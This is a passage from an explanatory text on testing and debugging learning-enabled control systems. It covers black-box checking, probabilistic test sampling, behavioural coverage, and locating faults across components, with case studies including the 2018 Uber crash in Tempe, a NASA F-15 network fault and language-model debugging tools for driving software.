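Testers who have requirements but no full specification can use *black-box checking*, which Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis proposed in 1999. A program sends inputs to the system and builds a hypothesis, a finite-state machine that reproduces the outputs seen so far. A *model checker* then examines every behaviour of the hypothesis for violations of the requirements. If the model checker finds a violation, the program runs the same inputs on the real system. Either the system violates the requirement too, or the hypothesis was wrong and the program corrects it. If the model checker finds no violation, the program tests whether the real system behaves like the hypothesis, and corrects the hypothesis if they differ.

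In *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) tested black-box checking on 77 finite-state models of real communication software and embedded controllers, none of them neural networks. Black-box checking checks the requirements against each hypothesis while the machine is still being learned, whereas many engineers learn the complete machine first and check only at the end. Where complete learning was possible, black-box checking found violations using an average of 3.4 percent of the queries needed to learn the complete machine first.

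The method also worked on systems it could not learn completely. In a set of 30 programs based on controller software from the company ASML, it found 94 percent of the violations of safety requirements. One of these systems had 3,966 states, but hypotheses with an average of 29 states were enough to show that it violated 5 of its 17 requirements.

On some of the simpler systems, Pellen and colleagues compared black-box checking with tests generated directly from the requirements. Black-box checking found every violation in all 50 repetitions. The direct tests found only about 70 percent of the violated requirements, even though the researchers allowed ten times as many tests as the number of queries black-box checking had needed.

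These results concern how quickly the method finds bugs. A reported violation is certain because the program has reproduced it on the system itself, but a search that finds no violation does not prove that none exist. In most of the experiments, the researchers already had the true model and could stop when the hypothesis matched it, which a tester of an unknown system cannot do. Pellen and colleagues say it is typically unrealistic to assume a known limit on the number of states. Even with a specification, the W-method would have been impractical for many of their systems, which had up to 200 different inputs and so allowed at most two extra steps beyond the known states.

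### Probabilities for the operating domain

An operating domain has no natural list of states, so engineers have to write one. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) starts with an *ontology*, a structured description of everything that may occur in the domain and how those things are related. For its main example, a driverless train, the ontology covers the track, signals, weather, roads and other traffic. It divides each property into classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong wind, so every situation belongs to exactly one combination of classes.

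Combinatorial testing that covers each combination once would not show how often the system fails, because it does not choose cases in proportion to how often they occur. Wiesbrock illustrates the effect of proportions with a network that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures an accuracy of 94 percent, while one with the opposite mixture measures 86 percent. In Germany, where he puts the ratio of dogs to cats at three to four, the accuracy would be 90.7 percent.

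He therefore adds a probability to every combination. Millions of probabilities are too many to write down by hand, so the engineer gives only the distribution of each property and a few functions for how the properties depend on each other, for instance that rain reduces the number of pedestrians. An algorithm then calculates the probability of each combination. The tester draws combinations at random with these probabilities and turns each into a concrete test. The tester can also sort any existing test results into the same classes and reweight them. Either tester of the cat and dog network could have reached 90.7 percent this way.

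The model also provides a rule for when to stop. Let p₀ be the highest acceptable failure probability and p the lower value that the developers expect. The required number of tests is

n ≥ [z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀))]² / (p − p₀)²

where z₁ and z₂ depend on the permitted risks of rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one. If p₀ is 0.1 percent, p is half that and both risks are 5 percent, then z₁ and z₂ are both 1.645 and the tester needs about 31,500 runs. This is ten times the 3,000 clean runs that give the same upper bound. But a controller that fails in 0.05 percent of runs has only a 22 percent chance of passing 3,000 in a row. The larger test allows some failures, so a controller that good will usually pass it.

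A system can have an acceptable average failure rate over the whole domain and still fail too often in one part of it. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a train must miss a person on the track in at most one case in 100 million. A system that missed light-skinned people once in ten billion cases and dark-skinned people once in 50 million would roughly meet this limit on average, if the groups were equally common. He therefore asks for separate evidence for each group. This requires many test runs, since a domain with 1,000 classes would need 3 million runs without a failure to support a bound of 0.1 percent in each class.

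The resulting guarantee is statistical, and it holds in service only if the model's probabilities match real use. The model assigns no probability to conditions missing from the description, such as heavy wing-tip tanks.

Wiesbrock also proposes that engineers keep dividing the domain until the failure rate is probably the same throughout each class. He admits that this can hardly be done systematically with realistic resources, but argues that a rough model is still better than none.

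### Coverage of behaviour

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring coverage by what the whole system does. The paper covers vehicles and robots with large pre-trained models, but the idea also suits smaller controllers. The approach relies on a symbolic description of the world, in which software represents objects, their relations and events explicitly instead of as pixels or neuron outputs.

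They define coverage at three levels. Semantic coverage concerns the objects, relations and changes of state that the tests have exercised. For the wing-leveller, these might include "wings banked and still rolling outwards" and "gust during recovery". Safety coverage concerns known ways of failing and dangerous combinations of conditions. Assurance-boundary coverage concerns the edges of the region where some other guarantee applies. For the backup controller in the earlier example, a tester would concentrate on states where V is just below or above 31,200, because the monitor selects which controller to use there.

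An advantage of this approach over neuron coverage is that testers can see from a gap in the list which test to add. If no run included a gust during recovery, they can add one, but they wouldn't know what to add if they learned only that neuron 212 never exceeded its threshold. Failures also become more informative. Zheng and colleagues want testers to record the conditions and history behind each failure and group similar cases, so that engineers can learn when to stop trusting the trained controller.

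The approach gives no formal guarantee. Full safety coverage would mean that the tests had exercised every failure mode on a list, which can include only the failure modes people know about. Zheng and colleagues present a research agenda, and they give no formula for the coverage percentage and no experiment showing that higher behavioural coverage finds more faults. They propose using tests near the boundaries to choose the thresholds at which a monitor switches controllers, but state that these thresholds provide empirical evidence rather than formal guarantees. For the wing-leveller, tests could suggest switching at a lower value of V to allow for sensor delay, but only a proof that includes the delay would show that the backup can always recover from there.

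## Tracing a failure to the responsible component

A failed test run shows that the closed loop misbehaved, but it usually doesn't show which part needs to change. A *failure* is the wrong behaviour, such as wings that settle 3 degrees from level, and a *fault* is the defect that caused it. *Responsibility* concerns what ought to be changed.

Delseny and colleagues use a standard definition of a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of a change in the system that may lead to failure. Engineers often have to infer the fault or decide what counts as one, and the wording allows for this. They may also know the fault and choose to leave it in place, as the F-15 team did with the network trained on the wrong nozzle data.

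### Where the fault can lie

When a trained controller fails, the fault may be in the controller, the process that produced it, or the test. The table gives an example of each for the wing-leveller.

| Location | Example |
|---|---|
| Training data | No example includes heavy wing-tip tanks |
| Objective | Training rewards a small average tilt, so a brief large swing costs little |
| Training code | A mistake reverses the sign of the roll rate in some examples |
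| Weights | Training stopped before the network had learned the task |
| Sensor processing | The reported roll angle is 3 degrees too high |
| Integration | The network expects degrees but receives radians |
| Simulator | The simulated aircraft responds faster than the real one |
| Requirement | The 2-degree limit is stricter than the aircraft needs |

Delseny and colleagues describe three learning errors that can lead to wrong weights. *Approximation error* means that no choice of weights would make this kind of network compute the desired function, so a different network is needed. *Estimation error* means that suitable weights exist, but the training examples are only a sample and favour different ones, so more data is needed. *Optimisation error* means that the training procedure fails to find the weights that fit the examples best, so better training is needed. A black-box test cannot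 distinguish between these errors, because the tester sees only a wrong command in every case.

### The replacement test

One way to look for a fault is to swap a component for a correct one and run the failed case again:

1. Record everything that determined the failed run, including the starting state, the disturbances, any random seeds and the contents of the controller's memory.
2. Repeat the run without changes to confirm that it still fails.
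3. Replace one component with a correct version and run the case again.
4. Put the original component back and do the same with the next one.

If the failure disappears, changing that component is enough to prevent it in that run, but this does not prove that the component contained the fault. A backup controller that takes over in time would also prevent the failure, even if the only fault was in the trained controller.

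The test needs a correct version of each component. A simulator can easily supply the true roll angle in place of a sensor's estimate, but developers don't have a correct version of the network, so they may have to substitute a simple rule, such as u = −φ, or a human pilot.

In a closed loop, replacing a component also changes everything that happens afterwards. The aircraft follows a different path, so a gust in the fifth second may hit it at a harmless angle. The failure may then disappear by chance, so the tester should repeat the comparison on many similar runs.

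### When either of two changes works

Suppose the sensor software reports a roll angle 3 degrees higher than the true one, and the network learned the rule u = −(reported angle) from correct angles. In flight, its command is

u = −(φ + 3)

The wings settle where the command is zero, at φ = −3. This violates the requirement to stay within 2 degrees of level.

Engineers could correct the sensor software. They could also retrain the network on the biased readings, so that it learns to subtract 3 degrees. The table shows the result of each combination.

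| Sensor software | Network | Final tilt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 3° high | Trained on correct angles | −3° | Fail |
| Correct | Trained on correct angles | 0° | Pass |
| Reads 3° high | Trained on biased angles | 0° | Pass |
| Correct | Trained on biased angles | +3° | Fail |

Either change alone removes the failure, but making both causes a failure on the other side. If two teams each repaired their own component without telling the other, the aircraft would still fail its test.

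The replacement test cannot show which component is responsible here. A specification might settle which component is at fault, for example by requiring the sensor software to report the true angle, but engineers would still have to decide which one to change. Correcting the software would also correct a cockpit display that uses the same reading, while retraining the controller might be quicker if the sensor came from another company.

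### When only a joint change works

Now suppose the network learned to subtract 6 degrees from the reported angle because it was trained with an older sensor that read 6 degrees high. The new sensor reads 3 degrees high, so the wings settle at +3 degrees. Replacing only the sensor with a correct one makes the wings settle at +6 degrees. Replacing only the network with one that follows u = −(reported angle) makes them settle at −3 degrees. The wings come level only if engineers replace both.

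A tester who replaced one component at a time would find no single replacement that worked, and might conclude that the correct sensor was worse than the faulty one. Testing combinations would reveal which components to replace, but with ten components there are 1,023 combinations to test.

The result also depends on what "correct" means. Here the correct network is the one that would work with a correct sensor, but a network retrained for the new sensor would subtract 3 degrees and pass without any change to the sensor.

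A set of changes is minimal if it removes the failure and no smaller part of it would. The phrase "the responsible component" fits only when there is exactly one minimal set and that set changes one component. The case with the 3-degree sensor bias and the network trained on correct angles has two minimal sets, each changing one component. With the network that subtracts 6 degrees, the only minimal set changes two components.

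### Components that adapt to each other

Ordinary software can also contain errors that cancel out, but learning makes them more likely and harder to notice. Training adjusts a network to whatever inputs it receives, including another component's mistakes. If a programmer subtracts 3 degrees to compensate for a sensor, the correction is visible in the code, but a network that learns the same correction spreads it over weights that do not trace to any requirement. An engineer who later repairs the sensor gets no warning that the network depends on the sensor's error. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" (Sculley et al., 2015) describes this kind of dependence as "changing anything changes everything".

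*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) measures such effects in a photo-captioning system with three learned components. A visual detector lists words for what it finds in the picture. A language model turns those words into 500 likely captions without using the picture. A reranker then chooses the caption that fits the picture best.

The researchers had no better components to substitute, so they paid people online to correct the outputs of the existing ones. For example, workers removed objects that were not in the picture, or chose the best of the reranker's top ten captions. The researchers fed the corrected outputs back into the system and asked other workers to judge the final captions. They did this for 1,000 images.

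| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Correcting the reranker helped more than correcting the detector, although the system's designers had expected detector improvements to help most. The reranker acts last, so a better choice there can make up for earlier mistakes if at least one of the ten captions is good. For 19.2 percent of the images, most workers found no good caption among the ten. The large gain shows that the reranker is worth improving, but it does not show that most of the faults were there.

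Correcting the three components separately gained a total of 27.5 percentage points, and correcting them all together gained 29.1. The components' effects were therefore nearly independent on average, but they interacted more strongly in individual cases. In one picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When workers removed the computer from the list, the caption got worse, because the language model assigned such a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses that it generated a caption about a person instead.

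Correcting only the detector's words for activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8 to 57.1 percent, a difference of seven images that could be due to chance. Nushi and colleagues attribute the drop to the language model, which sometimes could not form a sensible sentence from the corrected words.

Tracing a failure is easier in the captioning system than in a controller. Information passes through the captioning system once, and people can read what one component sends to the next. Correcting a word list also does not change the next photograph, whereas correcting a controller's command changes every later sensor reading.

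### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

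| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects her as an unknown object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
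| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel, with the car travelling at 39 mph |

**Perception and prediction.** The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it often treated her as stationary. At other times it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, as a vehicle or bicycle might. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Better classification might have helped, but so might keeping the record of her movement, which the system could have done without knowing what she was.

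**Braking.** Uber had added the one-second delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would alert the operator and slow down gradually.

Removing only the delay would probably not have prevented the collision. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was going 43 mph and was about 22 metres from impact. At the system's maximum braking of 7 metres per second squared, the car would have needed about 27 metres to stop, even if the brakes had reached full force at once. The system also limited how quickly braking could build up. By a rough calculation with both limits, the car would still have been going over 30 mph when it reached her.

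The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could have interfered with each other and the brakes had no rule for prioritizing conflicting commands. This integration decision removed a component that might have compensated for failures in the others.

**Supervision.** The operator was streaming a video on her phone, which she had placed at the bottom of the centre console. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

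**Organisation.** About five months earlier, Uber had begun testing with one operator in each car instead of two. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings. It also had no safety division and no safety plan that assigned responsibility for assessing risks. The NTSB noted that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and concluded that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk.

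The investigation included several comparisons that resemble replacement tests. Volvo simulated how its own braking system would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. In the simulation, which assumed perfect sensors, the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, which detected the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. That version contained several changes, so the result does not show which were necessary.

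On these estimates, replacing the driving software, keeping Volvo's braking system active or having an attentive operator could each have prevented the crash. Identifying "the responsible component" is therefore difficult for the same reason as in the biased sensor example. The probable cause, according to the NTSB, was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate assessment of risks and oversight of operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB's regulations do not allow it to assign blame, and its findings served mainly to support recommendations for changes.

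Uber changed several parts at once. It kept an object's movement history when its classification changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, removed the braking delay, left Volvo's braking system on, and put a second person back in the car. Before the crash, its test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times, and its operators had reported pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Uber had trained its operators for such encounters but had not designed the software to account for them.

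### Working backwards from a bad output

NASA researchers have combined black-box tests with analysis of individual components. In *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems* (Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet, 2010), they examined a research model of the F-15's control system that included online networks. They had no requirements document and did not know whether the model contained faults.

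The first tests varied 11 controller settings, with the range of each divided into five parts. The 487 combinations tested covered every choice of parts for any three settings, and each run simulated ten seconds of flight with one combination. Slightly more than half of the runs produced "not a number", the value a computer returns when a calculation has no meaningful result.

They then searched for settings that made this failure more likely. The setting that stood out was the gain that determines how strongly the conventional controller responds in roll. Fewer than 10 percent of runs with a gain between 0.54 and 0.60 succeeded. But the failure was also common at lower gains, so no part of the tested range was safe.

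Next they removed the neural networks and repeated the test cases, and the failure disappeared. Since the roll gain was also linked to the failure, they focused on the network that adjusted the roll command. They recorded its inputs and outputs until they found a moment when it received ordinary numbers and returned "not a number" (NaN).

They gave those inputs to a model checker, which had run out of memory on the complete system but could handle the roll network's code on its own. The model checker traced the failure to an exponential function whose input had no limit. An exponential can quickly exceed the largest number a computer can store, and further arithmetic may then produce "not a number". The failure disappeared when the researchers limited that input.

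The fault was in the network's code, although the statistical search had pointed to a gain in the conventional controller. Lowering the gain would have made the failure less frequent without removing the fault. Thompson and colleagues did not try to establish whether the mistake was in the original design or its implementation.

This network learned during flight, but the same method could find such a fault in a frozen network, because the fault was in ordinary code. The method worked because the researchers could recognise a bad output at the boundary of one component. They could not recognise a left turn command that should have been a right turn from the output alone, because it would still be a valid number.

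### Root causes in driving systems

Driving software often passes information through a chain of modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. *MoDitector* (2025) notes that it can be hard to tell whether a failure comes from the planning module or from the perception and prediction modules that supply it. It aims to generate dangerous scenarios in which a chosen module causes the failure. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) adds that most modules run in every scenario. A record of which code ran therefore does little to narrow the search for the fault.

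*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure in Apollo, an open-source driving system, in which a car stayed behind a nearly stationary vehicle although it had room to overtake. The planning module was reacting reasonably to a prediction that the other vehicle would get in the way. The fault was in the prediction module, where a filter with an incorrect condition discarded the more likely predictions.

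The HINT tool uses language models to search for such faults. It first finds the interval in which the robustness value was negative and reconstructs the traffic scene. It then checks whether each suspected module's inputs explain its output, to help separate the original fault from its effects on later modules. Within the suspected module, HINT compares what the design documents require with what the code does, and ranks sections of code by how far they depart from those requirements.

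HINT was tested on nine real bugs from Apollo's history and 63 deliberately inserted faults. It identified the correct module for eight of the real bugs. The faulty class (a unit of program code) was among its top five suggestions for seven, but ranked first for only two. When HINT chose the wrong module, it usually chose a neighbour of the correct one. In every case, the failure followed within five seconds of the faulty behaviour, and slower failures could be harder to trace.

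When the researchers supplied the correct module, HINT included the faulty class in its top five for eight of the nine real bugs, while Claude Code, a general-purpose programming tool, did so for five. On the inserted faults, however, Claude Code ranked the faulty class first in 57 percent of cases, compared with 46 percent for HINT.

The benchmark's construction also makes the answers clearer than they may be in practice. The researchers changed one function in a working version of Apollo and kept the case only if the working version passed and the changed version failed. This is a replacement test, so every case has at least one known repair in a known place. The benchmark was not designed to include failures that disappear only when engineers change two components together.

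### When experts disagree about the cause

Incidents outside a simulator are harder to repeat. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 past incidents involving the software in Volvo's driverless haulage trucks. For each incident, the researchers had the software from before the repair, a recording from the vehicle and a short report that sometimes gave the wrong time or suggested a wrong cause.

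Several language-model agents examined the evidence independently, using different methods. Only one agent saw the cause suggested in the report, so that a wrong suggestion would not mislead the others. The system ranked an explanation higher when several agents had reached it. In 10 of the 12 cases, its top three explanations named a file that the engineers had changed. A single agent with the same language model and tools did so in 8. The median cost per incident was $8.69 for the group and $0.94 for the single agent.

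Two Volvo engineers who knew the real repairs then judged the explanations. One accepted at least one of the top three in nine cases, and the other in only four. In three cases, the system found the right file or module, but neither engineer accepted its explanation. In another, both accepted the explanation although none of the suggested locations matched the repair, which covered 17 files. Locating the repair and explaining the failure are therefore different tasks, and even specialists may disagree about whether an explanation is correct.

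In one incident, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp that represented a forbidden drop, but in some repeated runs it drove onto the ramp. The person who reported this had seen the truck briefly exceed its speed limit, and blamed the speed control for lacking *hysteresis*, a gap between the thresholds for switching something on and off. Hysteresis was missing, but from a different component, which let the truck search for undrivable ground only below a certain speed. The brief excess speed had switched off the search, so the truck didn't detect the edge. The single agent followed the reporter's suggestion and missed the fault.

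A speed controller that never exceeded the limit might also have prevented this failure, but the fault in the search would have remained. An analysis of one recording cannot test such alternatives. Seegers and colleagues describe another tool, ROCAS, that can test them by rerunning a simulated scenario with different software and physical parameters. ROCAS needs a scenario it can replay, whereas their own method needs only the recording.

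### Looking inside the network

HINT and the Volvo system look for faults in program code, so their success rates do not show how well anyone can find a fault in learned weights. One approach borrowed from ordinary software is *spectrum-based fault localisation*, which looks for parts of a program that are active mainly in failing runs. For a neuron, a common score is

suspicion = (failing runs in which it is active) / √(all failing runs × all runs in which it is active)

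The score is 1 for a neuron that is active in every failing run and in no passing run.

Suppose the wing-leveller's network is

u = relu(−φ) − 0.5 relu(φ)

The neuron for positive tilts has only half the intended effect. A tester runs ten cases from tilts between 20 and 30 degrees, and ten from tilts between −20 and −30 degrees. The ten positive starts fail because the wings return to level too slowly, and only the neuron for positive tilts is active in those runs. The ten negative starts pass, and both neurons are active in them because the wings swing slightly past level. The neuron for positive tilts scores 10/√(10 × 20), or 0.71, and the other scores 0.

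The method has identified the right neuron but not which of its weights is wrong. The tester could double the weight on the neuron's output, giving relu(φ), or the weight on its input, giving 0.5 relu(2φ). The two repaired networks issue identical commands. As with the biased sensor, either change works alone, but together they make the response to positive tilts twice as strong as intended.

Failures are even harder to trace in larger networks. If most neurons are active in nearly every run, their scores will be almost equal. A record of which modules ran in a driving system has the same problem, because nearly all of them run. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* found a link between failures and certain pathways through a network, but this does not prove that changing the weights on those pathways would prevent the failures. To check, the tester would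 have to change the weights and rerun the tests.

### Repairs that cause new failures

Retraining a network on the cases it failed can change its behaviour in cases it used to pass. Suppose the wing-leveller follows u = −kφ, where k is its only adjustable weight and equals 1. From a tilt of 60 degrees, the wings swing 2.6 degrees past level and the run fails. Lowering k to 0.9 makes the response gentler, so the wings swing only 1.8 degrees past level and the run passes.

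Now suppose one wing carries more fuel than the other, so that the aircraft would roll at a steady 1.9 degrees per second if the controller did nothing. The wings settle where the controller's command cancels this effect, at a tilt of 1.9/k degrees. With k = 1, they settle at 1.9 degrees, just inside the limit. With k = 0.9, they settle at 2.1 degrees, which is outside the limit, so the repair has caused a new failure.

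A larger network could learn to respond more gently only at large tilts, and so pass both tests. The single-weight controller has what Delseny and colleagues call an approximation error, which retraining cannot remove. But the larger network may not learn the better rule if its developers retrain it only on the failed case. They need to include cases that the old version passed, and then test the new version afresh, because the earlier statistical evidence does not apply to the new weights.

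A repair outside the network can have a more limited effect. NASA's limit on the input to the exponential function changed the calculation only when the input exceeded that limit. Engineers could similarly add a rule to the wing-leveller that reduces its command only at tilts above 30 degrees. The network's commands at smaller tilts would stay the same, but engineers would still need to test how the aircraft behaves as it crosses 30 degrees.
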